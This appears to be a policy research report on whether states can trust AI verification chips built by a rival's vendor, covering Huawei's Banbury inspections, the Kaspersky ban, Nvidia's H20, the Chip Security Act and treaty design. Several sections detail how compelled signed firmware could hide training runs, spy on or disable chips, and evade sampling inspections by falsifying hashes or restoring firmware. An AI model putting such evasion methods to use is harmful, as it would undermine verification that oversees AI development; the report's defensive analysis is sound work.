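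| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report or review | A vendor learns of a flaw in its product | An agency finds or buys a flaw | A vendor learns that attackers are using a flaw |
| First deadline | Two days | None for vendors | 24 hours |
| Who receives the information | Industry ministry, then the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | An interagency board, and the vendor if the board agrees | National response team and ENISA |

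The EU's first deadline is shorter than China's, but its reporting duty gives governments much less information about flaws. In the earlier example, the vendor itself found the flaw in version 7, and no one was exploiting it yet. The vendor would have had to tell the Chinese ministry within two days, but in Europe it could have fixed the flaw without reporting it.

Even so, about 50 security experts objected to the EU's plan in an open letter in 2023. They warned that governments could use the reports for spying and that a shared collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. The final law lets a national response team delay passing a report to other countries for security reasons. Fewer people then know about an unfixed flaw, but the first government to receive the report still does.

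## What governments have done about a rival's chips and updates

Governments already have to decide whether to trust products whose vendor answers to another state, usually without knowing what that state has asked the vendor to do. Britain inspected Huawei's code for a decade and then ordered the company's equipment removed from 5G networks. The United States banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from sending updates to American customers and rejected its offer of outside review. In 2025 China questioned Nvidia about tracking and remote shutdown functions in its chips, while the US Congress was considering a bill that would openly require location checks.

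### Huawei's inspection centre in Banbury

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owns and funds the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, directs its work and decides which products it examines.

By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, according to HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Huawei had accredited their new building to hold all its source code. They examined 39 products that year and aimed to cover every relevant product at least once every two years. The head of the NCSC chairs the oversight board, a Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audits the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. A state relying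 on a rival's verification chips might struggle to get terms this good.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still accepted that these arrangements had sufficiently reduced the risk to national security. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered only "limited assurance", as did the next two reports. The inspectors had found that Huawei's engineering was poor and that they couldn't match the code they were reading to the equipment in use, but they hadn't caught Huawei spying.

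The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were elementary, such as default passwords or places where an overlong message could overwrite part of a device's memory. In 2019 it found critical flaws in broadband equipment code that handled users' connections. HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that Huawei's repair added a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects, but it said that anyone who knew about them might be able to exploit them.

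Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the 2019 report confirmed that the company's technology has no backdoors, or hidden ways in (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC's statement was much narrower, covering only the defects that the inspectors had found. The inspectors also couldn't rule out a backdoor in the installed software without proof that it came from the source code in Banbury.

### Matching the code to the equipment

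To get that proof, inspectors compile the source code themselves and check that the result matches the image on the installed equipment. The board calls this binary equivalence. The centre first tried it in 2011 and failed, because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the following year, ahead of schedule. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the inspectors had worked from incomplete code for about six years.

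Having the complete source code didn't solve the problem, because Huawei couldn't reliably produce the same image from it twice. Its engineers and the centre worked on four trial products. By early 2018 they had succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it needed other software that their networks didn't have.

When the centre looked into the cause, it found build machines that still contained code from earlier jobs. Some compilers' output varied with the settings of the computer they ran on. Components with apparently identical version numbers had significantly different contents. The centre and the NCSC agreed that redesigning the whole build process would be better than continuing to correct it product by product.

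A year later the centre had matched eight builds. This was progress, but each match still took a special project instead of coming out of Huawei's normal process, so the NCSC doubted that the progress would last. Huawei promised to provide matching builds for every carrier product it officially released in the UK from December 2020. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) again reported eight matched builds and found no overall improvement in software quality.

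The centre was aiming for equivalent images, which needn't be identical. Two builds of the same code can differ in harmless details, such as the time of compilation. These details change the hash, so inspectors can't just compare hashes and have to explain every difference. They wouldn't have to do this if vendors made their builds exactly repeatable.

A matching build is also evidence about only one release. It gives little assurance about a different signed image that Huawei might later send to a single base station.

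Huawei's practice of routinely shipping different firmware to different customers would have made such an image harder to spot, because one more variant wouldn't have looked suspicious. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of the software for the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five belonged to a global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so it couldn't rely on inspections in other countries.

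When the centre found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, though in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the details of a problem of national significance. Because of China's two-day reporting rule, a flaw that British inspectors report to Huawei could now reach Chinese officials before British operators have fixed it, at least if Huawei sells the same product in China.

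The maker state also takes a risk when it lets a rival's inspectors read its vendor's source code, because it should expect them to learn things they could use elsewhere. GCHQ, for example, conducts hacking operations as well as defending British networks. Nothing in the board's reports suggests that GCHQ used what it learned from Huawei's code in those operations, but China or the United States would surely consider the possibility before opening up an AI chip.

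### Why Britain changed its mind in 2020

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G networks. It kept the company out of the core, which controls the network, and limited its share of the rest to 35%. By then China's National Intelligence Law had been in force for two and a half years, and the oversight board for the centre in Banbury that examined Huawei's products had twice given only limited assurance. The government still thought it could manage the risk, largely because of the centre's work.

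That May, the US Commerce Department tightened its sanctions on Huawei by requiring chipmakers anywhere in the world to get an American licence before making chips that Huawei had designed with American technology. NCSC analysts expected Huawei to have to redesign its products around other companies' processors, or build them with new and untested tools. They thought it would be extremely challenging, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the resulting equipment.

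The American rule also affected the inspectors. Their evaluation centre was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the US sanctions list, so Huawei might no longer be able to send it designs and firmware images. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company that wasn't on the list. By then the British government had already announced, on 14 July, that operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027.

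The Council on Foreign Relations also puts the American sanctions first among the reasons for the reversal. Domestic politics probably contributed, since 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March. But the NCSC's technical argument is convincing even without the politics. The sanctions, imposed by an ally of Britain, had made its analysts lose confidence that they could keep inspecting the equipment. The analysts didn't claim to have discovered anything new about Chinese intelligence.

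A similar problem could arise with verification chips, because their supply chains cross many borders. If the relying state's trust depends on regular inspection of the vendor's designs, a third country's export controls could interrupt the inspections even if both parties to the agreement want them to continue.

The UK government made the ban legally binding in October 2022 with directions to 35 telecoms companies, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The companies had to remove Huawei equipment from sites important to national security by January 2023 and from network cores by the end of that year. The government had extended the deadline for cores by 11 months because a few operators might otherwise have had outages. Full removal will have taken almost seven and a half years from the first announcement.

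The formal reasons were broader than those given in 2020. The UK government's *DRAFT Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* cited cyber-attacks by the Chinese state and Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law. Huawei was already subject to that law when Britain let it into 5G, so the law alone can't explain the ban. The law mattered more once the government could no longer rely on inspection to offset the risk.

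### Kaspersky and the ban on updates

Antivirus software requires an unusual amount of trust because it can read almost every file on a computer, and its vendor may send it new instructions several times a day. On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, from selling such software in the United States. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security called this the first action of its kind. The ban rested on a 2019 executive order that lets the department block foreign technology. The test in the bureau's *Final Determination* was whether Kaspersky's products posed an "undue or unacceptable" risk, so the department didn't have to prove that anyone had misused them.

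The risks the Commerce Department identified included that Kaspersky is subject to the Russian government's jurisdiction, control or direction, and that its software gives that government access to sensitive customer information (Holland & Knight, 2024). The Department of Homeland Security had made a similar argument in 2017, when it ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products and said that Russian law lets intelligence agencies request or compel the company's assistance. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also cited Russia's offensive cyber capabilities and its capacity to influence Kaspersky, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Russian Cybersecurity Firm to Entity List, Issues ICTS Restrictions* (2024).

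The department considered updates dangerous because Kaspersky could use one to install malicious software or withhold one that a customer urgently needed. A vendor of verification chips could do either. If it withheld a security fix from a few hundred chips, it would leave them open to attack without signing anything improper.

The ban therefore covered copies that customers had already installed. Kaspersky could keep updating them until 28 September 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *First Ban on Company Sales Over Technology Risks*. The deadline applied to changes in the program and to "signature updates", which are descriptions of newly discovered malware, not digital signatures. Customers didn't have to remove the software, but the department advised them to, because without updates it would protect them less over time. Fenwick's *BIS Prohibits Transactions with Kaspersky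 Lab in Its First Final ICTS Determination* makes the same point. The department evidently preferred an outdated program to one that a Russian company could still change.

A week or so before the deadline, Kaspersky's software replaced itself on many American customers' computers with UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the transfer, but some were surprised to find a program they hadn't chosen. Kaspersky had used its update channel to replace one security product with another, which is roughly the power that worried the department, though there is no sign that it meant any harm.

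Kaspersky replied that the decision reflected the political climate and "theoretical concerns", and that the department had not properly evaluated its products. The complaint had some basis, because since 2018 Kaspersky had moved much of its data processing to Switzerland and opened centres where governments and customers could review its source code. During the investigation it also proposed letting a trusted third party verify its products' security. The department had reached an initial decision in October 2023, then considered Kaspersky's written challenge and rejected both it and the proposed safeguards.

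The British experience suggests why outside review might not have been enough. The reviewer would have needed to match source code to finished software, as in Banbury, but for a product that changes daily. Approving each update before customers received it would also have delayed protection against new malware. The department could have tested such a scheme before rejecting it. Verification firmware would be easier to review, because it might need only a few updates a year.

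In 2017 the press also reported allegations that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to steal classified files from a National Security Agency contractor's computer (Mayer Brown, 2024). Kaspersky said its program had found the agency's hacking tools on that computer, treated them as ordinary malware and uploaded them for analysis. The company said it then deleted the files and gave them to nobody. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

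When it announced the ban, the department also put three Kaspersky companies on its trade blacklist for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities, but it published little evidence of the alleged cooperation. It may have had stronger classified evidence, but it didn't need to reveal any, because its case for the ban depended on what Russia could make the company do. A federal appeals court had accepted similar reasoning in 2018, when it upheld a law barring federal agencies from using Kaspersky products. The judges treated that law as a precaution against a possible attack rather than a punishment for a past one.

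### China's questions about the H20

China later raised much the same concern about an American vendor. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and to submit documents.

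The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It didn't publish any test of an H20, name any code or describe a flaw.

Nvidia answered the same day that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement under the heading "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He also distinguished hidden hardware functions from software that a customer chooses to run, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

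Nvidia's denial is credible, since a backdoor in a chip that many researchers examine could ruin the company if anyone found it. But even if the denial is true, it doesn't remove China's risk. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, so it almost certainly runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia could add a location report or a shutdown command in a later update and lock it to chosen serial numbers. Reber described what was in the chips at the time and couldn't know what a future government might order.

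China also had commercial reasons to make the accusation. It wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it was negotiating trade with Washington. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. It's hard to tell from outside how much of this was about security, but the worry had a basis in a real American bill.

Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool Nvidia announced in December 2025, could show which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The tool isn't hidden, so it doesn't contradict the denial, but it does show that Nvidia could report a chip's location with software, without a new chip.

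### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Supporters cite an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The bill would direct the US government to require a way to verify the location of exported chips. It had not become law as of 4 December 2026.

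The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. It could use software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and Commerce would choose among the permitted methods.

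The methods include periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site, formal assurances from a company that controls the chips, and the most demanding, the timed exchange of signals described earlier. Rehman, who disclaims legal experience, sensibly points out that the bill calls the inspections periodic but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

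The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. It quotes a clause from a version that predates the committee's amendments. That clause bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

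This clause doesn't support a claim that strong. It limits what the bill requires, but it doesn't ban a vendor from building a kill switch or stop the government from demanding one under another law. It also doesn't mention backdoors or spyware, and firmware that secretly copied data might not hinder a chip's functionality. A Chinese buyer who wanted a legal guarantee would need a clause that prohibited hidden functions.

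The Action Fund argues more convincingly that checking a chip's location is different from controlling the chip. A timed reply needn't reveal what the chip is computing, and companies rather than the government would hold the data unless they had evidence of smuggling. The Fund also argues that the location software would be transparent and under the owner's control. That should reassure an honest customer, but a smuggler who controlled the software could switch it off. A missing reply would then have to count as suspicious, and someone would have to go and look for the chip.

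The Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticizes the bill, arguing that any new mechanism gives attackers something else to exploit. Vendors sell the same chips to American and allied customers, so a flaw in the location check could reveal where sensitive government or military systems are. The center compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994, an AT&T researcher found a serious design flaw in that access feature. The comparison is a bit strained, because a location check doesn't hold a key to anyone's data, but the general warning about extra code is reasonable.

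A section of the 2025 Senate bill told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. The same group argued that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. That overstated the case, because the section called only for a study. But a foreign government could fairly take the section as a sign of where American policy might go.

Industry also disputes whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia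 didn't comment. The Action Fund mentions working prototypes on H100 chips.

Both sides may be partly right, because feasibility depends on the precision Commerce demands. The Action Fund expects timed signals to place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A signal takes about 0.8 milliseconds to travel that far and back through optical fibre. Each extra millisecond of delay, in the network or in the chip, widens the possible area by about 100 kilometres in each direction. Showing that a chip is still in Malaysia rather than China is therefore much easier than locating it to within 80 kilometres, which would require a nearby server and a very fast reply.

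The bill would set a public rule for every covered chip, and foreign researchers could examine the resulting firmware. It wouldn't give the government power to order a targeted update. Its indirect effect could matter more, because a vendor that had added location software to comply could no longer object, as Apple did, that a court was making it build something new. An order to run that software more often on particular chips, or to hand over the results, would be harder to resist.

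The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. By November the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed. The Chip Security Act is very probably among the three, but its final wording could differ from the committee's text.

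### A backdoor, a flaw or a law

None of the three governments has published proof that a vendor built a backdoor at its home state's request. They relied on other kinds of evidence.

| | Huawei in Britain | Kaspersky in the United States | Nvidia in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a backdoor | None published | None published, but press reports of one theft, which the company disputes | None published |
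| Evidence of flaws | Hundreds of documented problems | Not part of the main argument | None published |
| Legal exposure | Chinese law, among the formal reasons in 2022 | Russian jurisdiction, the main argument | A proposed American law |
| Government's response | Inspection, then removal from 5G by 2027 | Ban on sales and updates | Summons, then pressure on buyers |

Britain had by far the best technical evidence, but most of it concerned careless programming. Such evidence is useful because the vendor can respond to it. Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, and the board gave it credit for that. British officials also learned more about Huawei's equipment from this evidence than they would have by banning the equipment at the start.

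Vendors find it harder to answer concerns about what their home government could legally force them to do. Kaspersky could move its servers to Switzerland and open its code to reviewers, but the Russian government would still have power over the company and its staff in Moscow. The same argument applies to many companies that have done nothing wrong. If a ban requires only that foreign law could compel the vendor, China could refuse every American chip and the United States every Chinese one.

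Unlike in Russia and China, companies can fight government orders in American courts and sometimes win. This makes the American argument about Kaspersky stronger than the Chinese argument about Nvidia. But a Chinese official deciding whether to install an Nvidia update would have little reason to rely on a secret American court, particularly when Congress was openly discussing how to track the chip.

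## What each law means for a verification chip made by a rival

Suppose two states agree to limit AI training, and both use verification chips made by a vendor in one of them. The chips report where they are and how much computing they do, and each state can send inspectors to examine some of the other's chips. The vendor's home state could order the vendor to sign firmware that makes chips in that state's data centres under-report their work, so that the state can train a forbidden model. It could also order firmware that spies on chips in the other state or disables them.

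A law that suits one of these abuses may be nearly useless for the other. The abuses also differ in what access the maker state needs, how many chips it has to change and who might notice.

### Hiding a training run at home

The chips are easy to access when they are in the maker state's territory. The data centre's operator may knowingly install the altered firmware.

The number of chips depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Proposals usually express limits in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with such a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which estimates that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. That is 11,680 chip-days (16 × 730), so a state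 would need about 130 chips to finish in 90 days. It would need about 130,000 chips to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time.

These figures are for firmware that hides everything a chip does. Firmware that counted only every second clock cycle would hide half the work, so the state would need twice as many chips. It would need fewer if the chips were faster than the H100.

The vendor's engineers, the operator's technicians and the people training the model could all notice something wrong. Foreign inspectors could compare the chips' reports with the data centre's electricity use. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 130 of them would use about 1.3% of the power in a data centre of that size. If the firmware reported those 130 chips as idle, a careful inspector might find the discrepancy. But the firmware could instead report that they were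 running an existing model for customers, which the agreement would probably allow, and the total power use would then look normal.

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on cheating that uses thousands of chips for several months. A run on 130 chips would be well below that scale.

### Spying on or disabling the other side's chips

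Chips in the relying state are much harder to reach. The operator there would have to install the vendor's update without realising what it does, and any copied data would have to get out of the building. If the operator blocked all connections except the chips' treaty reports, spying would be very slow, because little data would fit in those reports.

But a spy needs to compromise only a few chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say that compromising a single device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Developers often split large models across several chips, so a spy might need a handful. To halt a big AI project, the maker state would have to disable thousands of chips, since the project could easily replace ten.

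The maker state might learn from the agreement which chips to choose. Under the draft treaty, each state submits a register of its large chip clusters, including locations and, where available, serial numbers, and updates it every 90 days. The treaty's technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China. An American agency would therefore have serial numbers for chips in Chinese data centres, the information needed to target an update. Aarne and Petrie suggest assigning chips to customers at random, so that nobody can steer a compromised batch to a particular buyer. This protects against a fault built in at the factory, but not against altered firmware, which a vendor can send after it knows where each chip went.

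The relying state's own engineers are most likely to notice altered firmware. They would discover a mass shutdown within minutes, so the maker state could probably use it only once, perhaps in a crisis. Spying could continue for months, but the relying state owns the chips and can examine as many as it likes. It can't do this when looking for a hidden training run in the maker state.

### The routes compared

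| Route | Whom it binds | What it can demand | Can it name single devices? | Can the state keep it secret? | How a company can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act | Any company close enough to the case | Help with a search; new software unsettled | Yes | Yes, if the court seals the case | Object in court |
| FISA orders | Any "specified person" | Help with surveillance or a search; new firmware untested | Yes | Yes | Object in the secret court |
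| Section 702 directives (repealed, but existing ones can run until March 2027) | Communications service providers | Help with surveillance; new firmware untested | Yes | Yes | Object in the secret court, at the risk of daily fines |
| British technical capability notice with a hacking warrant | Telecommunications operators | A new capability, then its use to obtain information | Yes, in the warrant | Yes | Seek a review before complying, then go to the tribunal |
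| British national security notice | Telecommunications operators in the UK | Any necessary step that doesn't need a warrant | Yes | Yes | Seek a review, then go to the tribunal |
| Australian notices | Component makers, software suppliers and many others | Existing or new capabilities, but no systemic weakness | Yes | Yes | Go to court on limited grounds |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Every organisation and citizen | "Support", which the law doesn't define | Nothing prevents it | Yes | Complain to officials; no clear way to sue |
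| China's vulnerability rules | Vendors of network products in China | Details of flaws within two days, but no signature | No, but the state can choose targets later | Yes, as to how it uses a flaw | Risk a fine |

The All Writs Act is the best-known of these routes, but it suits neither abuse because a court can use it only to support a case already before it. The Act is a realistic danger only to a foreign organisation that keeps its chips in an American data centre, where prosecutors could get a warrant.

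FISA orders could reach a foreign government's chips in Virginia, but they don't clearly reach the same government's chips in its own territory. Section 702 of FISA does cover foreigners abroad, but it mainly exposes what their chips send to the vendor's servers.

Both laws are for collecting information, so neither suits an order to hide a training run or shut down chips. An American official who wanted to hide a run would do better to find a willing vendor or try the Defense Production Act. To disable a rival's chips, the government might openly use export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that location reports could let a seller deactivate chips that end up in export-controlled countries. A state that relied on the chips for verification and was subject to those controls would see that feature as a threat.

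Verification can also bring a vendor under laws that might not otherwise apply to it. A vendor that receives the chips' treaty reports on its own servers is more likely to count as a provider under Section 702 or an operator under British law. The two states could make this less likely by having the chips report directly to an international body.

The British government could spy by using a technical capability notice followed by a hacking warrant. A national security notice is better suited to producing a false count, at least if the data centre's owner agrees to it. Neither notice is an obvious way to disable chips abroad.

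Australia has no large AI chip vendor, but its law can still matter because it covers foreign companies whose products are sold there. A relying state that studied only the maker state's law would miss this. The limits in Australia's law help a vendor more against an order to falsify reports than against an order to spy on a chip that only one government uses.

China's National Intelligence Law applies at least as well to spying on chips abroad as to anything done at home, because a Chinese vendor probably signs its firmware in China. To hide a training run, officials could invoke the Cybersecurity Law's duty to help protect national security, which might also cover disabling a rival's chips. The wording of Chinese law therefore offers little protection against these abuses.

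Of the routes in the table, only China's vulnerability rules can help the relying state cheat. If the vendor is American, Chinese officials could use a flaw the vendor had reported to make chips in Chinese data centres under-report their work. The United States would then have reason to doubt chips made by an American company.

### Examining one chip in a thousand

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Inspectors couldn't examine all of them closely, so proposals rely on random samples. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive testing of about one finished device in 1,000. If inspectors examine a share *p* of all chips and *n* chips have altered firmware, then

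chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors check one chip in 1,000, each altered chip has a 99.9% chance of escaping inspection. The chance that 1,000 altered chips all escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the inspectors have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. With only ten altered chips, that chance is about 1%.

The table applies the formula to training runs on H100s that last 90 days, with a single round of inspections.

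| Size of the hidden run | Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 12% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | 73% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | More than 99.9% |

A looser limit is therefore much easier to verify, because breaking it takes more chips. Inspecting a fresh sample each month also helps, raising the chance of catching the smallest run in the table from 12% to about 32% over the 90 days. Finding one altered chip is enough to expose the whole run, as Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking rules on AI training.

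Sampling is much worse at finding a few spying chips. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten, inspectors would need to examine about 26% of all chips. The relying state might do this, because the spying chips are in its own data centres. It could read the firmware of every chip and look for any that differed, but this would miss a hidden instruction that the vendor had put in every copy.

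Aarne and Petrie's sample comes from newly made devices. A chip could pass that test with unaltered firmware and receive an altered update a year later, so inspectors would also need to sample chips in data centres. Baker describes such inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The inspectors pick random chips by their unique identifiers, and the operator has to give them access.

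These percentages hold only if examining an altered chip reveals the altered firmware, which is doubtful when the vendor has signed that firmware. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors check whether anyone has physically tampered with the mechanism that authenticates firmware. That mechanism would accept the vendor's genuine signature and remain intact, so inspectors would find no sign of tampering.

Asking the chip for its firmware hash may not help either. Baker and colleagues warn that the firmware itself reports the hash, so malicious firmware might falsify it. They suggest that inspectors may need to strip a chip layer by layer and scan the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part holding the code that runs first. Inspectors would still need an agreed firmware image to compare with the scan. If they recognised altered firmware only one time in ten, the chance of catching at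 least one of 1,000 altered chips would fall from 63% to about 10%.

The maker state could also restore the ordinary firmware before the inspectors arrived. The draft treaty gives a state up to 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, a special visit to a suspected site. That would often be long enough to update a few hundred chips. Shorter notice and tamper-proof cameras would make this harder, but cameras can't detect an update sent over the network. As soon as inspectors named the chips they wanted to check, they would need to disconnect those chips or at least start recording their network traffic.

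### What researchers assume about the vendor

Verification researchers have considered vendors that work against a treaty partner, though mostly as a technical problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) warns that a state might deliver chips it has secretly modified to serve its own goals. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to defeat verification and doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop them.

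Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that even a capable state couldn't afford to modify thousands of chips one at a time in a laboratory, and therefore considers a backdoor in a whole production run the more serious threat. With a compelled signature, the maker state can pick out individual chips, as it could in a laboratory, but changing another thousand takes little more than sending a file.

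Baker and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem of a government that controls the vendor. They assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users might all collude in a government effort. Because an untrusted designer could abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates, they suggest revoking its key and letting the verifying party approve updates instead.

This would stop the maker state from ordering signatures, but it would give the same power to whoever held the new key. If that was the rival government, the maker state would have to worry about spying and shutdowns in its own data centres. Requiring both sides to approve each update could avoid this.

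Baker and colleagues also propose checks that don't rely on the AI chip. Devices that both sides have vetted could record the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work would add evidence. These checks are most useful against a hidden training run, which needs more people and equipment than copying data from one chip. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attacks.

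Researchers who assume full collusion don't need to ask which statute the government would use. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly exclude legal obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. This is reasonable in a technical study, but it leaves open how much a rival's laws should reassure a state.

### Courts or capability

A state that relies on a rival's chip might reasonably worry less about an American vendor than a Chinese one, because American companies have sometimes challenged orders in court and won, and American journalists and former employees have exposed secret cooperation with the government.

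This difference is real, but a relying state can't measure it well, because it can't count the companies that complied quietly and sees only those that resisted in public. Courts also can't protect a vendor that doesn't object. A government that loses in court can try another statute or persuade its legislature to change the law, as happened with Section 702, so a legal defence that looks promising at the start of an agreement might be gone five years later.

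The opposite view is that the relying state should ignore the law and plan for whatever the maker state is capable of. Governments already tend to do this, as the United States did when it banned Kaspersky's updates. Officials responsible for military secrets would find it hard to defend a decision that depended on a foreign judge's independence.

Taken strictly, however, this argument rules out every chip made by a rival, and probably every verification system. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told Congress in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He was defending a missile treaty with the Soviet Union and thought its several layers of checks were good enough.

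Assuming the worst also has drawbacks. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that fear of subversion could undermine mutual verification even if no one has cheated. As a last resort, the states could switch off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. They would then lose the income and services those chips provide, and might be less willing to keep the agreement.

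The law probably offers more protection against a hidden training run than against spying. A large hidden run involves many people for months, and any of them might object or talk to a reporter, so it matters a good deal whether they could do so safely. Spying might take only one firmware image and a few engineers, so a state relying on the chips would be wise to protect them as if the vendor had already been ordered to sign altered firmware.

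### A treaty clause against compelled signing

The two states could promise each other not to order, request or buy altered firmware for verification chips. A ban on orders alone would be too narrow, because a government can also ask a vendor for help or pay for it. Each state would also have to promise not to obtain the chips' signing keys or the separate keys that certify a chip as genuine, and not to use flaws in the chips.

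China's two-day reporting rule would conflict with such a clause. China could exempt verification chips from the rule, or the vendor could report each flaw to both governments at the same time. Simultaneous reports would be fairer, but both governments would then know how to attack the chips before the flaws were fixed.

The draft treaty's article on information gathering forbids states to interfere with one another's "national technical means", such as satellites, or to deliberately hide things from them. Firmware that hid a training run might break this rule, but firmware that spied on a rival or disabled its chips probably wouldn't. Neither this article nor the one on monitoring chip use mentions orders to vendors, so a separate clause would make the obligation much clearer.

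Each state would also have to put the ban into its own law, as Congress did in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. An American vendor could then cite a statute that specifically prohibited the order, a far better defence than Apple had in 2016. A British vendor could tell a Judicial Commissioner that the notice required something Parliament had banned. Even an Australian notice would be easier to resist, because Australian law gives a company a defence if complying in another country would break that country's law. A Chinese vendor could cite a similar law, but there is no obvious body to enforce it.

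The draft treaty voids any contract that stops people from reporting violations, and requires states to protect whistleblowers from prosecution and offer them asylum. But a gag order is a legal command, not a contract, so it would need its own exception. An engineer would be safer if national law stated plainly that no gag order applied to reports about verification chips.

If the relying state found spying firmware on one of its own chips, it could easily prove part of its case by publishing the image, because anyone with the vendor's public key could confirm that the signature was genuine. If the image also contained a check for serial number 1001, few people would believe the vendor had released it by accident.

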